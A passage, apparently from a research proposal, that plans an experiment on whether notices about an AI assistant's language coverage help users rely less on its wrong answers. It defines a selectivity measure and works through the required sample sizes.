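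A notice's selectivity is the fall in the use of wrong answers minus the fall in the use of right ones, both measured in percentage points against the group that saw no notice. If a notice reduced the use of wrong answers by 20 points and right ones by 5, its selectivity would be 15. If it reduced both by 15 points, its selectivity would be zero, because it would have made people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers would also record people's final answers, the time they spent, and whether the notice made them feel that their language was the wrong one to ask in.

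This would need far more people than the 45 per language pair in the bilingual experiment. If each person judged one wrong answer, each group would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the use of wrong answers, at the usual 5% significance level. Five groups in three languages would require roughly 5,300 people, plus the English-speaking groups. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several answers. A smaller number could keep using the assistant for two or three months to show whether the effect fades.

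If the coverage statement were clearly selective and the source-language notice were not, companies would have good reason to use only the coverage statement. If neither did better than "AI can make mistakes", the notices would not have helped anyone get the fee right, and supporters of disclosure would have to argue from people's right to know where an answer comes from.
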